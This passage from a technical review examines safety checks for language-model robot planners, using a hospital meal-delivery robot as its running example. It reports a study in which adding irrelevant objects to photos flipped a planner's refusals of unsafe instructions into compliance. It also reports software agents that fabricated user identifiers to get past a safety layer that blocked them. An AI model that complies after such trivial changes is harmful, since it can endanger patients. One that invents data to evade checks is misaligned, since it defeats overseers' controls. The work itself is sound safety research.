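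None of these three evaluations tested a robot in an unfamiliar room. Physical Intelligence reported tests of π0.5 in homes absent from its training data, but those results date from April 2025 and may not hold in a hospital ward. A new room changes the camera view, layout, lighting and background at once, so scores for each change alone are a poor guide to how a robot would perform there.

### Hazards from the robot's own steps

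Almost all of these scores count only completed tasks. If our robot knocked over the drip stand and then put the tray on the bedside table, the delivery would still count as a success. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) tries to correct this by recording safety signals alongside task success for 24 robot policies, on LIBERO and a set of simulated kitchen tasks.

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests the robot's planner in 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 safety risks, many of which appear only once the robot acts. In one example, the robot has to put an apple on a plate, and it discovers that the plate is dirty only when it opens the cupboard. It should wipe the plate before putting the apple on it. Wiping it afterwards would leave the same scene, so a check of the final state would miss the mistake.

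IS-Bench attaches each safety condition to a step. Some conditions must be met before the risky step, such as moving a bottle of oil away before turning on a burner, and others after it, such as turning the burner off. A run counts as a safe success only if the robot completes the task and meets every condition that its actions triggered.

GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks but only 33.8% of all tasks safely, so more than half of its completed tasks broke at least one safety condition. It met 81.5% of the conditions that applied after a risky step and 16.7% of those that applied before one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was safer, completing 78.8% of the tasks and 42.5% of all tasks safely.

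These models had already received a general reminder to consider hazards. Also asking them to list the risks before planning raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's safe successes to 52.5%, but GPT-4o's stayed at 33.8% and its completed tasks fell to 53.8%. Giving GPT-4o the exact safety conditions helped it most, doubling its safe successes to 67.5%. The models could often plan around a hazard once it was specified, but identifying it was harder. This is a problem for open-ended work, where nobody can specify every safety condition.

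Some of the failure comes from perception. When Lu and colleagues marked the visible objects with boxes, the share of risks that the models identified in advance rose by an average of 13.5 percentage points. Their simulator doesn't include people, so it can't test situations such as a patient reaching for the tray or a visitor walking into the robot's path.

The scores come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and current planners may well do better. Later studies can't be compared directly with these scores because they use only parts of IS-Bench. *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (2026) samples tasks from four hazard categories. *SafeBranch* (2026) counts only 110 of the 161 tasks as defining any safety risk, and uses 78 of those for training and 32 for evaluation. It also adds two sets of altered scenes to test whether a trained model has learned about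 hazards or only about the tasks it practised. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that tests for robots and other embodied agents remain concentrated in household simulators.

### Refusals that change with the scene

A planner can also avoid harm by declining an unsafe instruction. In *Refusals That Bend*, Lin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a planner keeps declining when something irrelevant in the room changes. They gave Gemini Robotics ER 2, the DeepMind planner, a written set of safety rules and 1,121 pairs of a photograph and an instruction, all of which the dataset's creators had labelled unsafe. The planner refused 846 of them. A plan that removed the hazard or substituted a safer task also counted as a refusal.

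For each refused task, the researchers used an image editor to make twenty versions of the photograph, each with a different everyday object added. At least one object turned the refusal into compliance for 171 tasks, or 20.2%. Twenty attempts give a planner many chances to comply, so the rate per attempt is a fairer measure. An added object reversed the refusal 5.68% of the time on average, compared with 0.24% when the researchers asked again with the original photograph.

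Which object was added made little difference. In a sample weighted towards the less stable refusals, adding an object chosen to suit the task reversed the planner's refusal in 20.7% of attempts on average, compared with 19.0% for an object drawn from a fixed list. In one case, the planner refused to put travel bags beside a fire exit, then agreed when an orange was added to the picture.

The evidence covers one planner, and another model judged whether each plan complied. No robot carried out any of the plans. Traces of the editing might also account for part of the difference, since the repeat questions used unedited photographs. But Lin and colleagues checked a sample of the edited images, and 92.6% met all their requirements, including that nothing else had changed.

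Refusals were most stable when the instruction named a hazard or the photograph already showed one, and least stable when both looked ordinary and the danger came only from combining them. Delivering a meal to a patient who must not eat is one such danger. Our robot might notice the "nil by mouth" sign and refuse on Monday, then deliver the meal on Tuesday because a visitor has left a bag on the chair.

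## Checking the robot's generated knowledge of its surroundings

A robot that plans from a scene graph can follow a "nil by mouth" sign only if the model that generated the graph included the sign. Any check on the plan also depends on the sign being in the graph.

### From camera image to planner facts

*Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning* (Rana, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes typical steps for building and using a scene graph. First, a detector or a vision-language model lists the objects in the image. A vision-language model then uses that list to generate the objects' attributes ("red", "open") and relations ("on top of") in a single reply, since asking about every pair of 20 objects would take 190 questions. The reply has to follow a fixed format so that other software can read it. Finally, the planner looks up the facts it needs, such as the names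 of all red objects. If several objects fit the instruction, or none does, it can ask the user. A reply can follow the format and still be wrong, for example by listing a hot tray as cold.

Some robots calculate the relations between objects instead of generating them. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that builds a 3D map and records one object as "on" another if the first object's centre lies above the second's surface, within a set distance. An engineer can read and check that rule, though it relies on a learned model to outline the objects correctly.

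Other facts don't come from sensors. In *Integrated Exploration and Sequential Manipulation on Scene Graph with LLM-based Situated Replanning* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a language model guesses where an unseen object is. The robot adds the guess to its graph and replaces it if the object isn't there. This is a sensible way to search for objects, but a safety check must distinguish guesses from other facts. The memory in *WorldLines* (2026) makes a related distinction by labelling what the robot observed separately from what somebody told it.

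### Kinds of error

*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between invented objects, wrong attributes and invented relations. Robots can also make errors by relying on memories of scenes that have since changed, or by acting on false general beliefs about what objects can do.

| Error | Example on the ward | Would a fresh picture help? |
|---|---|---|
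| Invented object | A bedside table that isn't there | Often, from another angle |
| Missing attribute | No record that the tray is hot | Rarely, since heat is hard to see |
| Wrong relation | "Cup on table" when the cup is on a shelf behind it | Often, from another angle |
| Outdated fact | "Door open" after a nurse has shut it | Yes, if the model recognises a shut door |
| False general knowledge | "This container is heatproof" | No |

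In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call a system's description of its immediate surroundings its local model, and its account of how things behave its domain model. Whether the container is heatproof belongs to the domain model, so the robot may identify the container, its position and its material correctly and still melt it.

Pandey, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Vision-Language Scene Graphs Serve as Memory*, measured errors in the local model. They used a vision-language model to build scene graphs from 8,335 frames of walks through simulated houses, where the simulator provided a record of what was visible. The graphs included only 24.1% of the visible object types and 1.1% of the relations. Of the object types they listed wrongly, 57% appeared nowhere on the walk. The model's room label changed 13.6 times per walk,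 although the true room changed only 2.1 times.

Low-resolution images and a narrow prompt explain part of this. With sharper images and a prompt that asked for all visible objects, the graphs included about half the visible types, but about half the types they listed were still wrong. Pandey and colleagues then renamed or dropped the types that the model often got wrong, which raised the share of correct entries from 47.5% to 65.7%. But the clean-up also deleted real objects, so a fixed set of rules could answer slightly fewer questions from the cleaned graphs (35.2%, down from 36.2%). If a hospital filtered out unreliable labels this way, its robot's graph might omit the oxygen hose.

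A robot can identify objects correctly but still get the spatial relations between them wrong. For example, "in front of the table" is a poor instruction if the table is round. *VIZOR* (2026) reports that its method failed in 241 of 638 cases with symmetrical objects, because it had to choose one of several possible fronts.

### Planning on faulty graphs: the SCOPE experiment

*SCOPE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the Li and colleagues above) tested planners on 100 scene graphs with logical flaws and missing attributes, using 300 instructions at three levels of difficulty. A language model wrote the graphs and instructions, and every method received the same ones. Standard planning tools checked whether each plan's steps could run. A language model then graded the valid plans from 0 to 4, and only a 4 counted as a success.

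| Method | How it plans | Executability (%) | Success (%) | Success on complex tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-As-Planner | A language model writes the plan | 29.7 | 27.0 | 18 |
| LLM+P | A language model translates the task for a classical solver | 48.0 | 41.7 | 30 |
| DELTA | A language model splits the task, and a solver plans each part | 67.0 | 46.3 | 31 |
| SCOPE | Like DELTA, but it repairs the graph when the solver fails | 92.7 | 70.7 | 55 |

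A classical solver searches for a sequence of actions in which every precondition holds. It won't skip a necessary step, as a language model might, but one missing fact can leave it without a plan. If the graph doesn't record that a microwave has a door that opens, the solver cannot plan to put food inside.

When the solver finds no plan, SCOPE identifies the action that failed and looks up its preconditions in a table. If the table has no entry for the action, a language model suggests what is missing. SCOPE adds the set of missing facts, σ, to the graph, which changes the state from *s* to *s* ∪ σ, and runs the solver again. It repeats this process until the solver finds a plan.

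Nothing in this loop checks whether the added facts are true. That is reasonable for SCOPE's main purpose of producing training examples, because the graph defines what is true in an imaginary kitchen, including whether the microwave is open. On a hospital ward, the same repair could record a container as heatproof just because the plan required it. A robot could still use the first half of the method to find missing preconditions, then check each one with its sensors or ask a nurse.

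The repair also starts only after a failure, and it only adds facts. If the graph wrongly lists the door of room 7 as open, the solver still finds a plan and no repair starts. The 70.7% therefore provides evidence about omissions but little about invented or outdated facts.

A model can still hallucinate even when its graph is correct. In a second test, a model trained on SCOPE's examples planned from graphs taken directly from a simulator. It failed on 111 of 300 tasks, and Li and colleagues attribute 21 of those failures to hallucinations, such as using objects that did not exist.

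### Why a learned world model cannot be assured

In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the problem is more basic than these error rates. A machine needs a model of the world to predict what its actions will do. Strong assurance requires engineers to understand how the machine builds that model and why it will be accurate. Learned networks are too opaque for this, and testing covers too few of the possible scenes to compensate. As a result, neither the model's accuracy nor any safety check that relies on it is assured.

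Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the problem with the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and "other", so the tracker never established where she was going. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the car combined its sensor data particularly poorly and that newer methods are better, but that nobody knows how to assure those either.

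How widely the argument applies depends on the confidence required. Bloomfield and Rushby are concerned with harms that must happen no more than, say, once in a million demands. Testing could give useful evidence to a hospital that would tolerate one wrong meal in a thousand, but no hospital should tolerate that rate for patients with severe allergies. Bloomfield and Rushby also claim that large language models have no world model and are therefore completely unpredictable. This seems too strong, and they acknowledge in the same paper that implicit models may emerge in training. Their main argument doesn't depend on the claim, since an implicit model that nobody can inspect gives no assurance either.

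### Remedies for distances and for meanings

The simplest remedy they propose is a guard, a conventional component that has its own simple sensor and can override the AI. Their example is automatic emergency braking, which can work from radar and a model of how the vehicle moves. Engineers can assure it for narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. A laser scanner that stops our robot when anything comes within half a metre works the same way, and it doesn't have to distinguish a patient from a drip stand.

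A hospital can sometimes replace the robot's recognition with a measurement or a look-up. A thermometer can measure the tray's temperature, and a contact switch can detect whether the door is open. No scanner can measure whether a patient may eat, but the robot can scan the barcode on the patient's wristband to find the diet record. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar change for a shuttle bus, which would not need sophisticated perception if it ran on its own track. The look-up will be wrong if the diet record is wrong, but the hospital already has to keep that record correct for its human porters.

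Independent sensing works better for checking distances than for checking meanings. A camera and a laser measure distance differently, so darkness affects the camera but not the laser, although both might fail to detect a glass door. The second check on meanings usually comes from another learned model, which may make the same mistakes as the first. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse systems are generally more reliable, but see no feasible way to show that the systems' failures are independent.

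Defence in depth arranges several protections in layers. In a nuclear power station, one system runs the plant, a second keeps it within safe limits if the first fails to, and a third shuts it down. The second doesn't have to be perfect, because it is there to make shutdowns rare. A robot could likewise have a cautious learned layer that steers it round anything the layer doesn't recognise, backed up by the laser scanner. This works for collisions because the scanner is simple enough to assure. The scanner can't detect a wrong meal, so the last layer against that error has to be something like the wristband check or a nurse.

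Their longer-term proposal is predictive processing, which they believe is how human perception works. The robot uses its world model to predict what its sensors will register next, rather than only interpreting each new image. It corrects the model after small errors, and a large error, which they call a surprise, triggers slower reasoning. For example, if a car ahead suddenly vanishes, the system might infer that a white truck it had failed to see against the clouds is blocking the view, and change lanes.

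This works well for distances, because every movement of the robot produces a new prediction to test. It works for meanings only when they have visible consequences. A patient who must fast looks much like one who may eat, so the robot would see nothing surprising as it served the meal. The robot may not discover that a container isn't heatproof until it melts. Even for distances, Bloomfield and Rushby expect only modest confidence from this design and still want a conventional guard behind it.

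### Practical checks

Engineers can still catch many errors with simpler checks. Suppose the robot passed room 7 at 11:40 and recorded the door as open. A nurse then shut it, and at 12:05 the robot received its instruction to deliver the tray.

**Expiry times.** The software stores each fact with the time it was observed and a lifetime. By the earlier formula for unchanged facts, if the door opens or shuts once every 20 minutes on average, the record stays at least 90% likely to be current for about two minutes. After that, the software should change "open" to "unknown" rather than "shut", since it has no evidence for either state. At 12:05 the record is 25 minutes old, so the planner can still use the doorway's position but must include a step to check whether the door is open.

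A robot may not need a sophisticated model to decide which facts to refresh first. In a simulated fetching task in *Memory for Attention* (2026), rechecking the oldest record first did as well as or better than a schedule based on how often each object had moved, at least in some settings. Old records are also worth keeping after they expire, because they can become useful again when a routine returns. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026) tested a memory that kept every room where the robot had seen an object. On the first day of an illness in the household, the robot found 23% of the objects within three rooms, and on the first day of a second illness it found 85%, though the samples were tiny (13 and 11 cases).

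**Consistency rules.** A program can search the graph for contradictions, such as a tray that is both in the gripper and on the counter, or a patient in two rooms. It cannot determine which fact is false, so the robot has to look again. It also cannot detect a false fact that is consistent with the rest of the graph, such as "door open." Long lists of rules cause trouble too. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that the expert systems of the 1980s declined partly because rules that were reasonable individually could be inconsistent or incomplete together.

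The software can check the fact against a second sensor by predicting what that sensor should read. The laser should measure several metres through the doorway if the door is open, but only the distance to the frame if it is shut. Our robot gets the shorter reading, which contradicts the old record that the door is open and is a good reason not to drive on. But the reading shows only that something is blocking the doorway, and a parked bed would give much the same result.

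The robot needs its camera to find out what the obstacle is. Oloo and colleagues' system, illustrated with a half-open door, checks every precondition of an action just before the robot performs it. It asks a vision-language model five versions of the same yes-or-no question and takes the majority answer. If the answers conflict, or the model's output rates the view as inadequate, the robot moves and tries again. If a precondition is false, the software corrects the graph and makes a new plan. After the action, it checks the effects in the same way.

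In 100 trials with a real robot, this system completed 88% of household tasks, compared with 76% and 69% for two earlier systems. In simulation, it averaged 66.5% with both checks, 53.0% with only the check afterwards and 41.5% with only the check beforehand. The check afterwards was more useful in simulation because the researchers had made grasping and cutting fail half the time, and those failures can be detected only after they happen. The check beforehand matters more for an irreversible step, because a check after the tray has landed on the patient's lap can't prevent the burn.

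The procedure would need to change before a hospital used it for steps such as releasing a hot tray. When the robot runs out of permitted viewpoints, the software accepts the latest majority answer even if doubt remains. For these steps, the robot should instead stop and ask for help.

Repeated looks can also give false confidence. Shrote, Kannapiran and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Is Not Ground Truth*, sent a Spot robot back six times to each of eight viewpoints from which an object was visible. Consecutive visits gave the same answer 90% of the time, whether it was right or wrong. From three of the viewpoints, the model missed a blue chair on all six visits, and it gave the same six answers after the researchers took the chair away. Neither moving the robot further between looks nor rewording the question got the model to detect the chair. Five matching answers about one photograph may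 therefore be little better evidence than a single answer.

The same model never reported an object in the 193 test images that did not show it, so a detection was much better evidence that an object was present than a failed detection was that it was absent. Shrote and colleagues based their remedy on this difference. When the robot looks for a remembered object and doesn't find it, it stops using that memory to navigate but doesn't record the object as gone. If it sees the object later, it starts using the memory again. The drawback is that the robot may ignore objects that are still there.

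At room 7, the robot should therefore ask the model from two positions whether the door is shut, rather than infer this from the model's failure to detect an open door. It then compares the answers with the laser reading. If they all indicate a shut door, the graph changes to "door shut" and the planner adds the steps "knock" and "open the door". If the model still classifies the door as open but the laser shows the way is blocked, the robot waits and calls a nurse.

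Neither sensor can detect why someone shut the door. The nurse may be washing the patient, so the robot should knock and wait for an answer. Once inside, it has to look again at the table, the patient and anything on the floor before putting the tray down, because its records of the room are as old as its record of the door.

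## Checking generated plans before and during execution

Our robot's planner has added "knock" and "open the door" to its plan now that the scene graph lists the door of room 7 as shut, but it is not guaranteed to do so next time. A separate program can check every plan for such steps, but only if someone has written the hospital's rules in a language the program can process.

### Two rules in temporal logic

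Suppose the hospital wants the robot to follow two rules:

- Rule 1: never come within a metre of a person while carrying the hot tray.
- Rule 2: do not enter room 7 until its door is open.

Temporal logic expresses such rules with yes-or-no facts and a few operators about time. In linear temporal logic, a widely used version, G means "at every moment", F means "now or at some later moment", X means "at the next step" and U means "until". If "near" stands for "a person is within a metre of the robot", the two rules become

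G (carrying tray → not near)

(not inside room 7) W (door open)

The arrow means "if the first is true, so is the second". W is a weaker form of U that does not require the door ever to open. With U, a robot that waited all day outside a locked room would break the rule. The checker also needs a separate formula for the goal, F (tray on table), because a robot that never leaves its charging point obeys both rules.

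### A faulty plan and its repair

Suppose the planner leaves out "open the door". A program translates each step into the facts it changes, then works through the plan from the starting state:

| Step | Robot's position | Carrying tray | Door of room 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Corridor | No | Shut |
| Go to the pantry | Pantry | No | Shut |
| Pick up the tray | Pantry | Yes | Shut |
| Drive to room 7 | Outside room 7 | Yes | Shut |
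| Knock | Outside room 7 | Yes | Shut |
| Go to the bedside table | Inside room 7 | Yes | Shut |

The last row breaks rule 2. The whole table is a counterexample, a sequence of states that leads to the violation. The software sends the counterexample to the planner, which adds "open the door" after "knock". The new plan passes the check.

That check assumed that only the robot changes anything. Model checking can drop this assumption. An engineer adds events outside the robot's control to the model, such as a nurse shutting the door or a visitor stepping into the corridor, and the model checker searches every order in which these events could happen.

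One of those orders is that the robot opens the door, a nurse shuts it again, and the robot drives into it. The model checker still passes the plan. Rule 2 stops applying once the door has been open, even for a moment. The formula is a fair translation of the hospital's sentence, but the hospital meant something closer to

G (going through the doorway → door open)

With this version the model checker does find the counterexample, and the planner can add a last look at the door before driving through.

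Rule 1 has the opposite problem, since no plan can satisfy it. A visitor can always walk up to the robot. The hospital has to turn it into a rule about what the robot does next:

G ((carrying tray and near) → X not driving)

*Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (Yang, Ward and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the Yang and colleagues above) uses a rule of this form for a small outdoor robot. If the robot detects a pedestrian, its next step must not be a drive command. The team asked a language model twice for a program that turns right at a junction. Conventional software converted each program into an automaton, which is a set of states with the permitted moves between them, and combined it with every possible sequence of sensor readings. One program passed. The other failed because it stopped for a pedestrian and then drove on without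 looking again, so it could hit a second pedestrian who arrived after the stop. A road test would have exposed this fault only if a second pedestrian had happened to arrive then.

Our robot's plan has the same fault if the robot checks the corridor for people only once, from the pantry. In the repaired plan, the robot drives in short stretches and checks again before each one.

The model checker then tests the goal and finds that the tray never arrives. The bedside table is less than a metre from the patient, so the robot stops short of it and waits. The hospital could put another table near the door, or write an exception for slow movements beside the bed. Someone responsible for the patient should make that choice, not the planner.

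### When somebody blocks the corridor

Suppose a porter parks a bed across the corridor while the robot is carrying the tray. The rules are the same, and the robot doesn't need to recheck the steps it has completed. But the rest of the plan has to change, and the new plan has to be checked from the robot's current state, with a hot tray in the gripper. The detour may go through doors or a lift that the earlier model left out. The robot's information about room 7 also gets older during the delay.

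*EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that replans when a robot cannot get through. The software records a fact such as "route-blocked" and removes the blocked connection from the planning problem. A language model then proposes a new plan, which a standard validation program must accept before the robot switches to it.

On a real robot in an office, producing an accepted plan took a median of 18 seconds in seven measured cases. By the earlier formula, a plan that depends on forty facts has about an 11% chance of at least one changing in that time. A simpler layer responded to people much faster, sending a new navigation command a median of 220 milliseconds after someone came within a metre. There was no contact, but the closest approach of 0.975 metres would still break the original version of rule 1, which is another reason to write rules about the robot's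 response. The next section, on limits on motion, covers how quickly the robot can physically stop.

The check also has to account for what happened before the blockage. Suppose a third rule allows only one meal per patient at lunchtime. If the robot has already delivered a meal to room 7 and the software checks the next plan without counting that delivery, the plan can include a second meal for the same patient and still pass.

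Yang and colleagues present a theorem that would save a lot of checking, under which a sequence of separately verified plans is also safe if moving from one plan to the next cannot itself break a rule. The theorem seems too broad. Two plans that deliver one meal each satisfy the one-meal rule separately but break it together, even if the move between them is harmless. Checking plans separately in this way does work for rules that concern only one step and the next, such as the pedestrian rule. For rules that depend on more of the robot's history, the software has to carry a record of each rule's status from plan to plan.

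### Four places to put the check

Checking the whole plan before the robot moves gives the strongest guarantee. If the search finishes without finding a violation, no behaviour of the plan in the model breaks a rule. This requires a complete plan, which a planner doesn't have if it chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one.

Safety Chip, which researchers at Brown University introduced in 2023, checks each action as the planner proposes it. A language model translates rules written in English into temporal logic, and a person can correct the formulas. Software then converts them into an automaton that tracks each rule's status. When the planner proposes an action, the software predicts how it would change the facts the rules refer to and the state of the automaton. If the result would break a rule, the software blocks the action and sends the planner an explanation, and the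 planner tries something else.

The guarantee covers only the predicted effects of the next action. Suppose the robot may hold a hot tray for at most ten minutes and may put it down only on a table. It picks up the tray and enters a corridor without tables, where it gets stuck behind a queue of beds. Every action it took was permissible, but after ten minutes it has no permissible action left. Dantas and colleagues describe this as a general limit of checking during execution, because a monitor can't assess actions that the planner hasn't generated yet.

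**Restricting generation** applies the rules while the planner is still choosing. SELP, from researchers at Purdue University (2024), also converts the rules into an automaton. Before the language model chooses each part of the plan, the software removes the options that the automaton does not allow. Suppose the robot is outside room 7 with the door shut, and the model gives "drive in" 60%, "open the door" 30% and "wait" 10%. The software removes "drive in" and rescales the others to 75% and 25%. The finished plan therefore obeys the formula, even if the model was unlikely to follow the rule unaided.

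This method needs access to the model's probabilities while it generates, which a hosted service may not provide. A plan can also obey every rule and still be bad. But evidence from software agents is encouraging. Dantas and colleagues report that Agent-C, which applies a similar restriction to agents in retail and airline tasks, raised GPT-5's compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100%, although they rate the certainty of the evidence for 100% compliance as very low. GPT-5's usefulness on the tasks also rose, from 66.1% to 70.6%, because Agent-C made it generate a permitted alternative instead of only blocking the forbidden action.

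**A classical planner** can take over the search completely, as in LLM+P above, with the hospital's rules added to the formal problem. Any plan it returns is correct for that problem. If it searches the whole space and finds no plan, that problem has no solution.

Classical planners are often too slow. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave two of them 48 deliberately hard problems in each of two domains, with a limit of 300 seconds. One planner solved 46% of the problems in the first domain and 65% in the second, while the other solved 27% and 15%. GPT-5.2 solved them all, averaging about 102 seconds per problem. That is a good reason to let a language model propose plans. A conventional program can still verify them, because checking a fixed plan takes little compute.

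Planning can also fail when the goal and the list of actions use different words for the same thing. Nukapotula and colleagues found that the classical planner Fast Downward solved every fully described household task when the terms matched. When they differed (for example, if the goal was a "heated" object and the actions produced a "hot" one), it solved 44% of tasks in one benchmark and none in another. Their own system solved 98–100% of these tasks by using a language model to match the terms, but the guarantee then depends on that matching. If the model equates "warm" with "hot", the validator will accept a plan for the wrong temperature.

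A classical planner also applies only the rules it is given. Fan and colleagues show an unsafe block-stacking plan that a classical solver produced without the rule about stacking order. When they ran the same kind of sequence on a real robot arm, the blocks collided.

| Where the check is | What it guarantees, in the model | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plan | No behaviour of the plan breaks a rule | No complete plan exists yet, or the search takes too long |
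| Each proposed action | The next action breaks no rule | The robot reaches a state with no permitted action |
| Generation itself | The finished plan obeys the rules | The plan is legal but poor |
| Classical planner | Any plan it returns reaches the goal and obeys the rules | It finds no plan in time, or the terms don't match |

Training the language model on verified plans is a useful addition to these methods but guarantees nothing by itself. A 14-billion-parameter model that Fan and colleagues trained this way broke a safety rule in 0–2% of test problems, depending on the domain. When they described the same problems in ordinary language, which the model hadn't trained on, the rate rose to 8% in one domain. Each domain had only 50 test problems, so even zero violations would be compatible with a true rate of around 6%.

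Training made an external checker far more useful. When the checker sent faulty plans back for another attempt, the trained model solved 97.5% of problems, compared with 25% for the same model without that training. A checker can stop bad plans from running, but the robot accomplishes little if the planner rarely produces a good one.

### Translation errors

All four methods check a formal version of the rules, the plan or the problem. If a language model wrote that version, it may be wrong, and the checker will then verify the wrong thing. A faulty scene graph also makes the check unreliable, because it gives the checker a false starting state.

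Dantas and colleagues cite Planetarium, a benchmark in which language models convert descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, the standard planning language. GPT-4o's output was grammatically valid in 96.1% of cases but had the correct meaning in only 24.8%, so a grammar check would miss almost all of the errors. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2% of cases.

The review rates the certainty of that 24.8–34.2% range as "Very Low", the lowest of its four levels, meaning that further studies would probably produce substantially different figures. The range comes from a single benchmark, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

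Newer models seem to translate plans better. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had language models convert plans into a formal model and a temporal-logic goal, then ran a model checker. The tests used written planning problems, not robots. GPT-4o's output was unusable for 34.6% of plans, compared with 6.9% for GPT-5. When GPT-5's output was usable, the check correctly classified 95.9% of plans as valid or invalid.

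But GPT-5 was more accurate without the model checker. When Ramani and colleagues asked it directly whether each plan was valid, it was right 99.6% of the time. Most of the difference came from good plans that the formal check rejected. Plans that passed the formal check were valid 99.4% of the time, about the same rate as plans GPT-5 approved directly. So adding a formal step doesn't automatically improve accuracy. In some cases, GPT-5's formal model passed the check even though it did not fully capture what the plan was meant to do.

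The formal route still has an advantage that these percentages don't measure, because an engineer can read a formula and correct it. That is practical for a hospital's standing rules, which someone translates once and uses for every delivery, but not for plans, which each need a new translation. It would be safer to have people review the rules and to have the planner write its plans in a restricted format that ordinary software can convert, as Yang and colleagues did with robot programs.

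Reviewers can also test a formula on short invented histories. For rule 2, they might check whether the formula forbids "door opens, door shuts, robot drives in". The original version doesn't, so this test would reveal the mistake in minutes. SELP uses another approach: it generates several translations, groups those that are logically equivalent and takes the largest group. This removes occasional slips, but not a mistake that the model makes nearly every time, as it might if it takes "until" literally.

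### The cost of blocking actions

Even a correct rule can have bad effects if the software only blocks actions. Dantas and colleagues highlight a study in which a safety layer blocked up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly.

These were software agents, not robots, and they used two fairly small open-weight language models to carry out transactions under written policies. When the safety layer blocked an action because the agent had not verified a user's identity, the agent often made up an identifier and tried again. The layer blocked many of those attempts too, and the agent got stuck in a loop of making up new identifiers.

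The review rates the certainty of this finding "Very Low" as well. The finding comes from one study in one domain, without confidence intervals, and nobody has replicated the figures. Two other benchmarks show a similar gap between completing tasks and completing them safely, but in one, an agent designed for safety narrowed the gap considerably. Agent-C's results also suggest that much depends on whether the software offers an alternative.

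Dantas and colleagues suggest a possible cause, which they describe as untested. A refusal may put the agent in a situation that was rare in its training, where it makes more mistakes, and each mistake takes it further from familiar situations. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes then grows with the square of the number of steps.

SCOPE's repair adds whatever facts a plan needs. A robot's planner could similarly record the shut door of room 7 as open, so it should not have permission to change the facts that the checker uses.

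Blocking a robot's action also has physical consequences, which stopping a software transaction usually doesn't. A robot that stops in a corridor is still holding a hot tray and may be in somebody's way. Before the robot sets off, the check should confirm that it will always have a permitted next step, such as taking the tray back to the pantry.

### Controllers that a language model writes in advance

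A hospital could make it less likely that a robot is blocked mid-task by verifying its complete decision rules for a building before each run. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October 2026, mostly on simulated grids. A language model writes the rules once, as a controller, and a model checker then checks whether the robot may use it on each new map. The language model makes no decisions during the run, so its random sampling can't affect the robot's behaviour then.

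The controller is a list of rules, each with a condition and an action. It follows the first rule that allows an available action. One rule allows any move that brings the robot closer to its next goal, unless the move would hit a wall or the moving obstacle, enter a goal too early, or risk a slip into the obstacle's path. Rules like this contain no coordinates, so the list can work on a map the language model has never seen.

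In the grid world, the robot has to visit three goals in order while an obstacle patrols a fixed route. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and slips to each side with probability 0.15. The robot must reach each goal with probability at least 0.8, avoid entering later goals out of turn with probability at least 0.8, and avoid the obstacle on each leg with probability at least 0.7.

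Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely each outcome is. A plain search for counterexamples would not help here, because a collision is always possible by chance. The checker, PRISM, considers every possible slip and adds up the probabilities of the runs that satisfy a requirement. Where a rule allows several moves, PRISM assumes the worst one. If the resulting probability still meets the threshold, any controller that follows the rules will meet it too.

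Arya and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a hypothetical case. The robot gets a new map, and the checker evaluates the robot's current rule list. The worst-case probability of reaching the second goal before the third is 0.793, just below the threshold of 0.8, so the robot can't use that list. None of the other lists in the software's library passes either. The software then has the language model write a new one, using the new map and three earlier ones. The new list scores 0.822 on the failed requirement and passes the others. The robot uses it, and the software adds it to the library. If no new list had passed, the software would have postponed the run by default.

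While the language model writes a rule list, the checker gives it detailed feedback. In one case, an early rule list avoided the obstacle with a probability of only 0.187, when it needed 0.7. The checker identified the rule responsible and a state where the only move it permitted had a 15% chance of a collision. The language model added "not risky" to the rule's condition, which excluded such moves on every map. On random grids, rule lists written with this feedback passed on 91.3% of new maps, compared with 77.0% when the model started again after each failure.

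The main test used maps that played no part in writing the controllers. The table shows the percentage on which each type of controller met every requirement:

| Controller | Random maps | Maps with a shared layout pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Rule list by Claude Haiku 5.5 | 91.3 | 89.4 |
| Rule list by GPT-6 Luna | 84.9 | 68.1 |
| Rule list by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.1 | 94.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 77.0 | 60.2 |
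| Decision tree with the same features as the rules | 57.7 | 59.7 |
| Decision tree with raw positions | 1.2 | 0.0 |

The main result, about 90% against at most 77% for the other methods, is for Claude Haiku 5.5. All three language models beat the other methods on average, though GPT-6 Luna's results on the patterned maps varied a lot between runs. People wrote features such as "closer" and "risky" by hand for this domain, and giving a decision tree these features closed more than half of the gap between the rule lists and the tree that used raw positions.

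The rule lists did less well in a simplified Pac-Man game. Arya and colleagues wrote them for games of 14 to 18 steps, and no controller of any type met the risk threshold in games longer than 20 steps. The threshold was very strict, only 0.009 above the lowest achievable risk at 50 steps, so these failures aren't strong evidence against rule lists in particular. They do show that a controller can pass on short tasks and fail on longer ones.

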